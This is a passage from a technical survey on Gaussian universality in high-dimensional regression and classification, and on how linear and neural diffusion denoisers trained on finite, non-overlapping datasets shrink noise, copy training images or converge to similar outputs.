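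Loureiro and colleagues used more realistic labels. They trained a four-layer network on real CIFAR-10 images to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. It reached about 75% accuracy, and they used it to label images from a GAN with 100 latent variables. They then fitted logistic regression to the features of a separate network, taken after 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through that network's training data. The Gaussian predictions of the training loss and classification error matched the measurements very well at every stage.

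### Real images

The same formulas work for ridge regression on real images. Loureiro and colleagues predicted the squared error for separating odd from even MNIST digits using raw pixels, random features, a fixed wavelet transform and a kernel, and for Fashion-MNIST using features from a trained three-layer network. The predictions follow the measured errors, including the peak at the interpolation threshold, and diverge from them only as n approaches the full 70,000 images. Under the Gaussian model, some rule fits all 70,000 labels exactly and could be learned from a large enough training set, but the error on real images never reaches zero.

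But the predictions fail once the measure of error changes. For the same ridge fits on Fashion-MNIST, the Gaussian model gives the wrong fraction of misclassified images. It also fails for logistic regression that separates animals from other objects in grey-scale CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier's outputs on these photographs have different tails from the Gaussian prediction, while its outputs on GAN images match it. The comparison changed both the images and the labels, so it does not show which causes the failure.

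### Images from a diffusion model

The largest test on generated data is in Ghane, Bao and colleagues' *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025). They used a diffusion model that Karras and colleagues trained on ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels (d = 12,288) to generate 10,240 images in each of 20 classes. They then fitted one Gaussian to each class and drew a second dataset from this mixture. Linear classifiers, trained with a squared loss on softmax outputs, reached matching accuracies on the two datasets at every training size from 128 to 4,096 images per class, in about 1,200 runs for each kind of data. The accuracies also matched in a less thorough test with the more usual cross-entropy loss.

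Each fitted Gaussian has no variance in at least 2,000 directions, because 10,240 images span at most 10,240 of the 12,288 dimensions. This flaw probably has little effect on the accuracies, since most of the variance is in a few directions.

Ghane and colleagues also extend the Lipschitz argument to diffusion sampling, which applies the denoiser hundreds of times. A Lipschitz constant even slightly above 1 at each step could compound into a very large one, so their theorem assumes that each step is a contraction, which never moves two points further apart. As evidence, they show that the norm of the image falls at each step. This is weak support, since a map can shorten every vector and still move nearby ones further apart. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, where the ideal denoiser is tanh(u/σ²), the distance between two points near u = 0 grows 2.2-fold between σ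 = 1 and σ = 0.5. Any sampler that maps noise to well-separated clusters must stretch some region like this. In a real image the norm still falls, because the sampler is removing noise from thousands of other coordinates.

The covariance of generated images causes a separate problem. The known universality theorems for such classifiers require all the eigenvalues to be of similar size, but within each class the leading eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent between 1 and 1.4. With eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the squared norm does not concentrate even for exactly Gaussian data. In high dimension, its mean is 1.64 and its standard deviation is 1.47.

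Ridge regression can handle power-law spectra because the resolvent damps the high-variance directions. For Gaussian data, the quantity 1 + q_i in the leave-one-out derivation has a relative standard deviation of about √(2df₂/(n(n − df₂))). With df₂ = n/2 and n = 10,000, this is 1.4%, whatever the spectrum. The finite-sample theorems of Cheng and Montanari also allow power-law spectra. No theorem covers such spectra for softmax classifiers, and the match that Ghane and colleagues found is still only empirical.

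### Losses other than the squared error

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, derive a formula for when the strongest claim fails. Let μ be the average of the fitted vector β̂ over training sets. For a new example x, the output is approximately

β̂ᵀx ≈ μᵀx + αz,

where z is independent standard Gaussian noise and α² = Tr[Σ Cov(β̂)]. The random part of β̂ spreads over many directions, so its contribution averages out to Gaussian noise. The mean μ is a fixed direction, and the output is Gaussian only if the data are Gaussian along it.

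With the squared loss, the equations for μ and α involve only second moments of the output, so the ridge error for a linear target is the same as for Gaussian data, even when the output is far from Gaussian. With other losses, the equations also involve averages of nonlinear functions of the output, which depend on the whole distribution of μᵀx. The derivation relies on a conjectured extension of a theorem for Gaussian matrices, and the formula for the output also assumes that β̂ is approximately Gaussian.

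In simulations with n = 50 and d = 30, Yaakoubi and colleagues drew each coordinate from a distribution with two peaks and mixed the squared loss with the absolute error. Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance gave the same test error under the squared loss alone, but a different test error once the loss included any absolute error. The new formula remained accurate with the mixed loss.

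The same happens on MNIST when one class combines the digits 3 and 6 and the other combines 4 and 7. Classification performance on Gaussian data with matching moments differs substantially from performance on the real images, which the corrected formula tracks. Each class contains two clusters, which a single Gaussian merges.

### Clusters and low-dimensional structure

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) studies Gaussian mixtures whose labels depend on one linear combination of the coordinates. Whether a single Gaussian predicts the error depends on how that combination lines up with the cluster means and covariances. In high dimension, a random combination is nearly orthogonal to any few fixed directions, which helps explain why Gaussian predictions succeed in experiments with random labelling networks. But according to Ghane and colleagues' summary,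 Pesce and colleagues found that even with random labels, a single Gaussian fails on raw CIFAR-10 images, though it works after a random feature map.

Real class labels usually line up with the clusters in the data, so the natural model is one Gaussian per class. Dandi and colleagues show in *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) that such mixtures predict the errors correctly in several settings, including random features and GAN images. This helps explain why Ghane and colleagues found agreement while Gaussian predictions failed on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where the model ignored some of the clusters. The number of components has to be limited, though, because a mixture with one component per image would match any dataset and predict nothing.

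Gaussian predictions can fail even when they use the correct class means and covariances. Mai and Liao, in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024), build each example from d independent factors, of which only a few carry information about the class. A good classifier puts substantial weight on those few. If they are not Gaussian, the classifier's output is not Gaussian either, however many other factors there are. The square loss is again an exception, since a classifier fitted with it does as well on a given test set as one fitted to the Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances.

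Low-dimensional structure causes the same difficulty, but in a form that is easier to handle. Yaakoubi and colleagues study data made of a signal in a fixed subspace plus independent Gaussian noise, with labels that depend only on the signal. Any non-Gaussian part of the output then comes from the signal. If the subspace has only a few dimensions, one can keep the signal's true distribution and treat everything else as Gaussian.

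### Heavy tails

The example with two levels of contrast extends to heavy tails. Multiply each Gaussian example by √r_i, where the r_i are independent random scales with mean 1. This leaves Σ unchanged, but the leave-one-out argument now gives

κ = λ / E[r/(1 + rq)], with q = Tr[Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹]/n.

Since r/(1 + rq) is concave in r, any spread in the scales raises κ above its value for Gaussian data. Even an example with a very large r_i contributes at most 1/q to the average, so the effective sample size is smaller than n.

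Experiments on generated images cannot test the Gaussian predictions for heavy-tailed data, because a Lipschitz function of Gaussian noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Ghane and colleagues cite a related result that Langevin dynamics, a random process that follows the score, needs exponentially many steps to produce a heavy-tailed distribution when started from a Gaussian. The Gaussian formulas may therefore fit a generator's output better than they fit the heavy-tailed data it was trained on.

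## Linear denoisers trained on finite data

A linear denoiser uses only the mean and covariance of its training images, so doubts about predictions that assume Gaussian data matter less here than for other generators.

### The noise variance as a ridge

Fitting a linear denoiser with unlimited noise draws per example amounts to ridge regression with the penalty λ = σ². With the sample mean μ̂ included, the fitted denoiser is

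D(u) = μ̂ + Σ̂(Σ̂ + σ²I)⁻¹(u − μ̂).

Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue s, the denoiser multiplies the deviation from the mean by s/(s + σ²). Replacing the estimated mean and covariance with the true ones gives the Wiener filter, which is the best linear denoiser.

### Finite data act like extra noise

The deterministic equivalent replaces Σ̂(Σ̂ + σ²I)⁻¹ with Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹, where κ = κ(σ²). Wang and colleagues conclude that, averaged over training sets and ignoring the error in the mean, the fitted denoiser behaves like the Wiener filter for noise of variance κ(σ²), which they call a renormalisation of the noise. The noise in the input has the smaller variance σ², so the denoiser shrinks the input too much.

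In the earlier isotropic example with σ² = 0.1 and n = d, κ is 0.370, and the average shrinkage factor falls from the correct 0.909 to 0.730. Suppose one direction instead has variance 0.1. A single direction among thousands hardly changes df₁, and therefore hardly changes κ. The correct factor in that direction is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while the fitted one is 0.1/0.470 ≈ 0.21. Training on a finite sample therefore lowers the factor by a fifth in an ordinary direction and by more than half in the weak one.

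In general, finite data multiply the correct factor by (s + σ²)/(s + κ). This ratio is close to 1 where the variance s is far above κ, and close to σ²/κ where s is small. In images, the high-variance directions are broad patterns such as background brightness, and the low-variance ones are fine detail. Fine detail also depends on the last part of sampling, when the noise is low and κ/σ² is largest. For isotropic data at n = d, it is 1.6 at σ² = 1, 3.7 at σ² = 0.1 and 10.5 at σ² = 0.01.

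Wang and colleagues checked the shrinkage factors on linear denoisers computed from 1,000 face images. The largest deviations from the Wiener filter occurred in low-variance directions at low noise, as the formula predicts. These deviations make the face smoother and closer to the dataset average.

### One noise draw or many

The denoising error comes partly from the average shrinkage and partly from distortions specific to each training set. The two-point equivalent includes both. For isotropic data at σ² = 0.1 and n = d, it gives a test error of 0.22 per coordinate, compared with 0.091 for the Wiener filter. At this sample size, the fitted denoiser does worse than returning the noisy input unchanged, which gives an error of 0.1.

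Earlier work on linear denoising mostly studied the opposite case, with one noised copy of each example and no ridge. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi (2023), in *Training Data Size Induced Double Descent for Denoising Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that previous calculations of test error had put the noise on the targets. They put it on the inputs and find that the denoising error follows a double-descent curve as the number of training examples grows. They give an asymptotically exact formula for data that lie along a single line and an approximation for data of higher rank. A follow-up, *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023), extends the result to arbitrary test data within a low-dimensional subspace and proves that overfitting is not benign there. Another, *Under-Parameterized Double Descent for Ridge Regularized Least Squares Denoising* (Sonthalia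 et al., 2023), shows that changing the ridge changes the sample size at which the error peaks.

For Gaussian data with an invertible covariance, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime*, obtain a very simple answer. When n > d and the training noise matches the test noise,

test error ≈ n/(n − d) × error of the Wiener filter.

Their proof replaces an optimisation over a random matrix with one over random vectors, but the formula for ridgeless regression gives the same result. For Gaussian data, the clean image equals the Wiener filter's output plus a residual independent of the noisy input. The residual therefore acts as label noise, which ridgeless regression amplifies by 1/(1 − d/n).

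The table gives the test error per coordinate for isotropic data at σ² = 0.1. For n < d, the first row uses the smallest-norm fit.

| n/d | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One noise draw | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.18 | 0.101 |
| Unlimited draws | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.092 |

With unlimited noise draws, the noise acts as a ridge penalty of σ² and the peak disappears, whereas a single draw adds no penalty and the denoiser fits the particular noise vectors in its training data.

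When each training example gets only one noise draw, the best training noise level generally differs from the test noise level. For isotropic data with n = 10d and test noise of variance 0.1, Ghane and colleagues' formula gives a best training noise variance of 0.041, but this lowers the test error only slightly, from 0.101 with matched noise to 0.098. At the same test noise level, if n is below 6.5d, it is best to train without noise, which makes the denoiser return its input unchanged. If the test noise is stronger than the signal, the best training noise is even stronger than the test noise. Sonthalia and Nadakuditi likewise found that the best signal-to-noise ratio for low-rank data is lower in training than in testing, probably because such data have no signal in most directions.

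Ghane and colleagues also tuned the training noise separately in each direction, using only the sample covariance. In their simulations with a strong signal, this single-draw denoiser had lower error than the one with unlimited draws.

### Halder's one-step generator

Halder (2024), in *A solvable generative model with a linear, one-step denoiser*, works out the distribution that a linear denoiser generates. The model scales each training example by e^(−T), adds one draw of noise, and fits a linear map from the noised examples back to the clean ones by least squares, without a ridge penalty. To generate, it draws a vector from an isotropic Gaussian with the mean and average variance of the noised data and applies the map once. The output is Gaussian, so it can be compared directly with the target, an isotropic Gaussian.

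Halder measures the mismatch in covariance by a second-order approximation to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the target has variance 1 and the generated covariance is Σ_G, this is ¼ Tr[(Σ_G − I)²]. When n > d and the noise is weak, it is approximately

d · Cγ/(1 − γ),

where C is proportional to the noise variance. When n < d, the leading term is d(1 − 1/γ)/4 = (d − n)/4, and a further term diverges like 1/(γ − 1) as n approaches d. The leading term counts the d − n directions in which the generated examples do not vary at all, at a cost of ¼ each. The approximation is generous here, since the exact divergence is infinite whenever a direction is missing.

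So the mismatch is infinite at n = d and falls steadily once n exceeds d. Halder contrasts this with general theory, which requires a sample size exponential in d to learn a distribution. The comparison favors the model because it only has to learn a mean and a covariance. The infinite peak comes from using one noise draw without a ridge, as in the table above.

Even with unlimited data, a one-step generator does not match the target distribution. Its input has variance 1 + σ² (after undoing the initial shrinkage), and the best linear denoiser divides this input by 1 + σ², so the output has variance 1/(1 + σ²) instead of 1. The mismatch is about σ⁴/4 per coordinate when σ is small. Halder uses this scaling to explain why real diffusion models improve with more steps, since each step then removes less noise.

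### The distribution after many steps

This loss of variance disappears with many small steps. Along an eigenvector of Σ̂ with eigenvalue s, the sampling equation becomes du/dσ = σu/(s + σ²), where u is now the deviation from the mean in that direction. The solution is proportional to √(s + σ²), so a starting vector with a very large variance σ² ends with variance s, and the sampler generates a Gaussian with mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂. Since Σ̂ equals Σ on average, the excess shrinkage at each step does not reduce the average variance of the generated images along a fixed direction.

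Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, calculate how far this Gaussian is from the true distribution when the data are themselves Gaussian, with unlimited noise draws. For n > d, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the generated one's samples, averaged over training sets, is approximately

(d/2) · [1 + (n/d − 1) ln(1 − d/n)].

This equals 0.5 per coordinate at n = d, 0.15 at n = 2d and 0.026 at n = 10d. For large n it is close to d/(4n) per coordinate. Σ does not appear in the formula because applying the same invertible linear map to both distributions leaves the divergence unchanged, and such a map can turn any Σ into the identity. A power-law spectrum therefore makes no difference once n exceeds d.

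A small divergence per coordinate can still be large in total. At d = 3,072 and n = 10d, the total is about 80, which is the average log-likelihood ratio between the two distributions for one generated example. Someone who knew both densities could almost always tell which distribution a single example came from.

### What regularisation changes

When n < d, the generated distribution has no variance in at least d − n directions and the divergence is infinite. Merger and Goldt avoid this with a penalty on the weights of a model that predicts the noise rather than the clean image. The penalised model removes less noise, and the generated covariance becomes Σ̂ + cI, where c sets the strength of the penalty. They obtain the average divergence with the replica method. Without terms that vanish as n grows, and in the present notation, it is

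(d/2) · [c Tr(Σ⁻¹)/d − (1/d) ∑ ln(1 + κ/s_i) + ln(κ/c) − (n/d)(ln(κ/c) − 1 + c/κ)],

where κ = κ(c) and the s_i are the eigenvalues of Σ. The formula closely matches their simulations, for power-law spectra and for covariances from CelebA (photographs of faces), MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Merger and Goldt find that when n < d, a steeper power law lowers the divergence at a fixed small c. Missing a direction matters less when the data hardly vary along it. A two-level spectrum shows the same effect. The table gives the divergence per coordinate at n = d/2 for isotropic data and for data in which a tenth of the eigenvalues equal 9.1 and the rest equal 0.1. The average eigenvalue is 1 in both cases.

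| Penalty c | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues 1 | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Eigenvalues 9.1 and 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 2.11 |

At c = 0.01 the uneven spectrum halves the divergence, mostly because of the size of c relative to the small eigenvalues. Here c is a tenth of the small eigenvalues, which are 0.1, and isotropic data have nearly the same divergence (0.51) when c is a tenth of their variance. The best c is about 0.67 for the isotropic data and 0.07 for the uneven data, and at these values the two divergences are almost equal. This agrees with Merger and Goldt's finding that the best penalty is smaller for steeper spectra. The best c also falls as n grows, since a large c hides structure that could otherwise be learned from the sample.

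Early stopping has a similar effect. At a given noise level, gradient descent learns each eigenvector of Σ̂ at a rate proportional to s + σ², so it learns the directions with little or no sample variance last. In a direction that the training set misses entirely, the fully trained model treats all variation as noise, which is wrong for new images. A model stopped early treats less of it as noise. In simulations with n = 0.6d, the test loss falls and then rises during training. The best stopping time is later for steeper spectra and for larger samples.

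The choice of loss affects how visible the problem is. If a missing direction has true variance 0.1, it adds 0.1 to a loss that compares clean images, whatever the noise level, but 0.1/σ² to a loss that compares noise vectors, which is 10 at σ² = 0.01. Merger and Goldt prove that linear models trained to convergence on either loss generate the same distribution. For steep spectra, the clean-image loss hardly changes between sample sizes at which the generated distributions differ substantially.

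### Why a linear denoiser cannot copy

A linear denoiser can overfit, but it cannot store individual examples. If the n centred training examples are the rows of a matrix X, multiplying X on the left by any n × n rotation that keeps the rows centred mixes the examples but leaves XᵀX unchanged. The new dataset therefore produces the same denoiser, even though it may contain none of the original examples.

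The generated examples have the same distribution as

μ̂ + (1/√n) ∑ g_i (x_i − μ̂),

where the g_i are independent standard Gaussian numbers. Each output is therefore a random blend of all n training examples. With n = 1,000, a typical weight g_i/√n is about 0.03, and even the largest of the thousand is only about 0.1. For the two training points at −1 and +1, the empirical score sends every sample to one of the points, while the linear model draws from a standard Gaussian, whose density is highest at 0.

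Neural networks copy training images when the training set is small. In Merger and Goldt's experiments on faces and CIFAR-10, images generated by a U-Net (a standard convolutional denoiser) most resemble their nearest training images when n is small. This resemblance fades as n approaches d, a trend the linear models do not show. Explaining copying requires a model whose output can depend on more than the mean and covariance of its training set.

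## Why models trained on different data generate similar images

When the training set is large enough, neural networks stop copying it, and two networks trained on sets with no images in common turn the same noise into nearly the same image. Linear denoisers trained on different data also generate similar images, and the two-point deterministic equivalent predicts how similar their images are.

### The observation

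Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping subsets of CelebA, each containing between 1 and 100,000 face images. With up to 100 images, each network reproduced its own training images, so the two networks' outputs had nothing in common. With 1,000, the outputs were distorted versions of training images. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that no longer resembled their training images.

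Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, mostly kept the data fixed. They compared seven diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, losses and noise schedules, using deterministic samplers and the same starting noise. Even for the two least similar models, an automatic copy detector matched about 70% of the image pairs. In one test they also changed the data, training a second model only on images generated by the first, and 80% of the pairs matched. GANs and variational autoencoders showed no such agreement.

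Wang and colleagues explain why diffusion models differ from GANs. Rotating a GAN's Gaussian input vector leaves the distribution of its images unchanged, so training does not determine which vector produces which image. A diffusion model learns the score, which the data distribution determines completely, and a deterministic sampler then assigns one image to each starting vector.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues used a sampler that injects fresh noise at every step, and they gave both networks the same starting noise and the same injected noise. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) varied the two separately in the original networks. The average cosine similarity (the inner product of two images after scaling both to length 1) was 0.91 when the networks shared the injected noise and 0.02 when they did not. With shared injected noise,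 changing the starting noise only lowered the similarity from 0.93 to 0.89. Replacing the injected noise had the most effect in the middle of sampling and less in the first or last fifth of the steps. The original experiment therefore shows that the two networks learned similar denoisers, but it hardly tests the sampling map from starting noise to image. Testing that map requires a deterministic sampler, which Wang and colleagues use.

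### A shared mean and covariance

Wang and colleagues trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer (DiT) on each of two separate sets of 30,000 faces from the FFHQ dataset, at 32 by 32 pixels. All four networks generated similar images from the same noise, and these images were closer to each other than to their nearest training images. Wang and colleagues then computed the linear denoiser for each set. The two linear models gave almost identical images, which partly resembled those from the networks. At 64 by 64 pixels, the linear images are visibly worse, especially around edges.

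Their explanation is that the two training sets have nearly the same mean and covariance. A linear denoiser depends only on these two statistics, and a network's denoiser is often close to linear at high noise, where sampling fixes the broad layout of the image. Two networks can therefore produce the same layout even if they have no training images in common. Evidence from individual images weakly supports this explanation. Images closer to the linear prediction also agreed better between the two sets, with a correlation of 0.24.

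### How much two linear denoisers disagree

Write y = u − μ for the difference between a noised input and the mean, and let v be a fixed unit vector. If we ignore the error in the estimated mean, the denoiser's output along v is vᵀΣ̂(Σ̂ + σ²I)⁻¹y plus a constant. Its variance across training sets is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The two-point equivalent with B = yyᵀ gives the average of the square as

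[vᵀΣ(Σ + κI)⁻¹y]² + κ² (vᵀKv)(yᵀKy)/(n − df₂(κ)), with K = Σ(Σ + κI)⁻² and κ = κ(σ²).

The first term is the square of the average, so it cancels:

variance ≈ [κ²/(n − df₂(κ))] · (vᵀKv) · (yᵀKy).

The mean squared difference along v between denoisers fitted to two independent training sets is twice this variance. Wang and colleagues interpret the three factors as the effects of sample size, direction and input location.

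Along an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue s, the factor vᵀKv equals s/(s + κ)², which peaks at 1/(4κ) when s = κ. With κ = 0.37, the factor is 0.68 at s = 0.37, but only 0.09 at s = 10 and 0.07 at s = 0.01. Every fit captures the directions with eigenvalues far above κ and misses those with eigenvalues far below it, so fits to different training sets differ mainly in the directions in between. As the noise falls, κ falls, and these differences shift to directions with smaller eigenvalues. In linear denoisers fitted to 1,000 faces each, the differences look like blurred facial outlines at high noise and fine speckle at low noise.

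**Input location.** A typical noised input lies about √(s + σ²) from the mean along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s. This contributes s(s + σ²)/(s + κ)² to yᵀKy, which increases with s and stays below 1. Two denoisers therefore disagree more about an image that is unusual in a high-variance direction, such as one with a very bright background. Wang and colleagues predicted the disagreement for individual noised faces at σ² = 1 and n = 1,000, and their predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.94. The predictions are less accurate at higher noise, probably because the two sample means also differ.

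**Sample size.** Summing over directions and averaging over noised inputs gives the total variance,

(df₁ − df₂)(σ²df₁ + (κ − σ²)df₂)/(n − df₂).

The mean squared difference between two denoisers trained on different sets of n examples is proportional to 1/n for large n, but it falls much faster near n = d. For isotropic data at σ² = 0.1, the difference per coordinate is 0.39 at n = d/4, 0.18 at n = d, 0.0019 at n = 10d and 0.00015 at n = 100d. Going from d to 10d examples reduces it by a factor of nearly 100, and the next tenfold increase reduces it by a factor of about 12.

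The variance formula assumes that v and y are not strongly aligned. When they are, the variance has an additional term proportional to (vᵀKy)², which can be as large as the value the formula gives. For example, at very high noise, the denoiser is close to Σ̂/σ². If v and y both equal an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the output is the sample variance in that direction divided by σ². For Gaussian data, the variance of a sample variance is 2s²/n, but the formula gives only s²/n.

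For a random isotropic y, Wang and colleagues show that the extra term is on average at most ‖K‖/Tr(K) times the main term, where ‖K‖ is the largest eigenvalue of K. This ratio is 1/d for isotropic data. In general the ratio is at most 1/(4(df₁ − df₂)), which is small whenever many directions have variances near κ. At high noise the ratio approaches the top eigenvalue's share of the total variance, which can be substantial for images.

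### From one denoising step to a finished image

A deterministic sampler with a linear denoiser, started from very strong noise, produces the image

x = μ + Σ̂^(1/2) x̄,

where x̄ is the starting noise scaled to variance 1 per coordinate. Two models therefore agree to the extent that their matrices Σ̂^(1/2) agree. The known equivalents cover resolvents but not square roots. Wang and colleagues close this gap with a classical integral. For any positive number a,

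√a = (2/π) ∫₀^∞ a/(a + ω²) dω.

Applying this to each eigenvalue of Σ̂, and then replacing each resolvent with its equivalent, gives

Σ̂^(1/2) = (2/π) ∫₀^∞ Σ̂(Σ̂ + ω²I)⁻¹ dω ≃ (2/π) ∫₀^∞ Σ(Σ + κ(ω²)I)⁻¹ dω.

The matrix inside the first integral is the linear denoiser at noise level ω, so the sampling map is a sum of denoisers over all noise levels. In 1960, Balakrishnan published a similar integral for any power between −1 and 0. If sampling starts at a finite noise level σ, the map becomes Σ̂^(1/2)(Σ̂ + σ²I)^(−1/2), and its deterministic equivalent is a double integral.

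The variance across training sets needs a double integral too, because it contains Σ̂^(1/2) twice. Each pair of noise levels ω and ω′ requires the two-point formula with two different ridges. Write κ = κ(ω²), κ′ = κ(ω′²) and K₂ = Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹(Σ + κ′I)⁻¹. Then the variance of vᵀx is approximately

(4/π²) ∫∫ κκ′ (vᵀK₂v)(x̄ᵀK₂x̄)/(n − Tr(ΣK₂)) dω dω′.

The formula again leaves out the alignment term. It also assumes that the equivalents hold uniformly over all the ridges in the integral, which Wang and colleagues do not prove. Their numerical values agree closely with direct calculations for linear models.

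The average of this variance over starting noise has a simpler form. Let m(s) be the average factor by which the sampling map multiplies the noise along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s:

m(s) = (2/π) ∫₀^∞ s/(s + κ(ω²)) dω.

Since Σ̂ equals Σ on average over training sets, the generated images have the correct average variance, s, in this direction. Of this variance, m(s)² is common to all training sets and the remaining s − m(s)² depends on the training set. Because κ(ω²) is larger than ω², m(s) is smaller than √s. If we average the images that models trained on different sets generate from the same starting noise, the result is therefore too close to the dataset mean.

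The same split explains how the disagreement depends on n. If κ is far above s at every noise level, m(s)² is negligible compared with s, and the two models' images differ by about 2s in this direction, as much as two unrelated images would. Adding data reduces this difference only once κ falls to around s. Wang and colleagues calculate that the absolute disagreement is largest in strong directions but starts to fall there at small sample sizes. In weak directions it stays level until n is larger, so two models need more data to agree on fine detail than on broad layout.

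Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, calculate the cosine similarity of the images from two linear generators. For isotropic data without regularisation, this similarity is m(1)², the square of the average of √s over the eigenvalues s of Σ̂. The table gives its values.

| n/d | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

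The similarity rises smoothly with n/d, without a threshold. On image data it is already high at smaller n/d, because a few directions contain most of the variance and two models learn nearly the same estimates of them from relatively few samples.

### Tests on neural networks

To test whether any of this carries over to neural networks, Wang and colleagues trained U-Nets on human faces (FFHQ), animal faces (AFHQ), churches and bedrooms (LSUN), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 32 or 64 pixels per side. They also trained DiTs on some of these datasets. The training sets contained 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 or 30,000 images, with two non-overlapping sets of each size.

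On FFHQ at 64 by 64 pixels, U-Nets trained on up to 1,000 images mostly copied them. Their images were much closer to the nearest image in their own training set than to the nearest one in the other network's training set. With 3,000 or more images, this difference disappeared. The sample size at which copying stops depends on the network and the resolution. Beyond that size, the generated images move closer to the linear prediction as the training set grows, and the two networks produce more similar images. Pairs of DiTs produced more similar images than pairs of U-Nets at every sample size.

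With n = 3,000 training images, the generated faces were smoother than real ones and closer to the average face, and they varied too little in the directions of medium and low variance. These differences disappeared at about 30,000 images. Wang and colleagues attribute the missing variance to the same excess shrinkage as in the linear theory. But in that theory the images from a single model have the right variance on average, and they measured images that one model generated from many noise samples. Sampling error in the estimated covariance Σ̂ therefore does not account for the missing variance.

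The pattern of disagreement fits the theory better. It was largest in the strong directions and fell most there as n grew. In the middle and weak directions, it stayed the same or increased.

The theory also uses only Σ and n to predict which starting noises make the two networks disagree most. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces at 64 by 64 pixels, the rank correlation between predicted and measured disagreement was 0.33 over 1,000 starting noises. A correlation this large would almost never arise by chance. The correlation weakened or vanished for small training sets, where the networks copy their training images, and it vanished when the two networks started from different noises.

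Still, a rank correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the ranking, and part of the correlation could have a simpler cause. The predicted disagreement is largest for starting noise that is strong in the high-variance directions, and such noise also produces images that are far from the mean and so have more contrast. If images with more contrast simply differ more, the correlation would be positive under almost any explanation. The networks also disagree by much more than the formula predicts, so most of their disagreement must come from something other than the sampling error in Σ̂.

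Wang and colleagues also tested training sets chosen to differ. They ranked the FFHQ faces by their position along the second principal direction and took sets of 3,000 from the bottom, middle and top. A further set combined faces from the two extremes. Networks trained on these sets agreed less than networks trained on random sets, and those trained on the top and bottom sets agreed least. U-Nets trained on 10,000 images showed the same pattern. This fits the explanation that agreement depends on the sets having similar means and covariances. Other explanations predict the same result, however, because selecting faces this way changes the whole data distribution, and with it the true score.

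Wang and colleagues obtained more specific evidence by training U-Nets for 250,000 steps instead of 50,000. The generated images first approached the linear prediction and later moved away from it. As the images moved away, the agreement between the two networks also declined. With larger training sets, the images stayed fairly close to the linear prediction for the first 100,000 steps. These results would be expected if the shared covariance causes the agreement, although the start of copying would also reduce both the agreement and the closeness to the linear prediction at the same time.

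Weakening the starting noise in the 50 strongest directions of the data gave a clean face on a grey background, and amplifying it there created visible artefacts. Changing it in the 200 weakest directions made almost no difference. The trained U-Net therefore responds to noise along the principal directions of the data much as the linear sampling map does.

### What the covariance leaves unexplained

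Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the networks' inductive bias, meaning the restrictions that architecture and training place on the learned function. They found that a trained denoiser shrinks each noisy image along directions specific to that image, while a linear denoiser uses the same directions for every image. The trained denoiser's directions are wave-like patterns that follow the image's contours and fill its uniform regions. Networks used such patterns even on artificial data for which other directions would have been better, so the bias does not come from the data alone. They think this strong restriction lets 100,000 images determine the whole function.

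The two explanations are compatible. The covariance can account for a shared layout, but not for sharp details that the linear images lack. If two networks trained on different images also generate the same sharp details, they must have learned the same nonlinear structure.

The architecture matters when data are scarce. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) reports that slightly different U-Nets, all trained on the same 1,000 CelebA images, generated different faces from the same noise, and the faces were not copies of training images. The networks' training data had the same mean and covariance, so a common covariance does not guarantee similar outputs. Zhang and colleagues found much better agreement between architectures on CIFAR-10, probably because architecture has less influence when the dataset is larger. But when they used the models to fill in missing parts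 of images, agreement was notably lower between U-Nets and transformers than within either family.

Agreement between two models also does not show that they are right. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as low variance between models, and note that two models can share an error. Maillard and Goldt give an exact example in which the data have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + β. The cosine similarity of two linear generators hardly depends on this single direction among thousands, but the two models' top eigenvectors are unrelated until n exceeds d/β². With β = 0.5, this happens at n = 4d, where the generated images already have a cosine similarity of 0.94, so the generators produce nearly the same images before either has learned the direction that structures the data.

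The directions of greatest variance in real images are easy to find, so the top eigenvectors agree even at small sample sizes. Maillard and Goldt therefore remove the differences in variance between spatial frequencies, then compare the leading eigenvectors of the remaining correlations in images from two diffusion models trained on separate sets of faces. The overlap rises sharply over a narrow range of sample sizes, both for their own U-Nets and for the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated. For linear models on faces with these correlations scrambled, the overlap stays near zero, but the cosine similarity does not change. A high cosine similarity therefore shows that two models have learned the same variances, but not that they have learned which features vary together.

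## Memorisation in random-feature diffusion models

Unlike a linear denoiser, a random-feature model with enough features can respond to each training image separately, and its regression is still solvable.

### The score model and its loss

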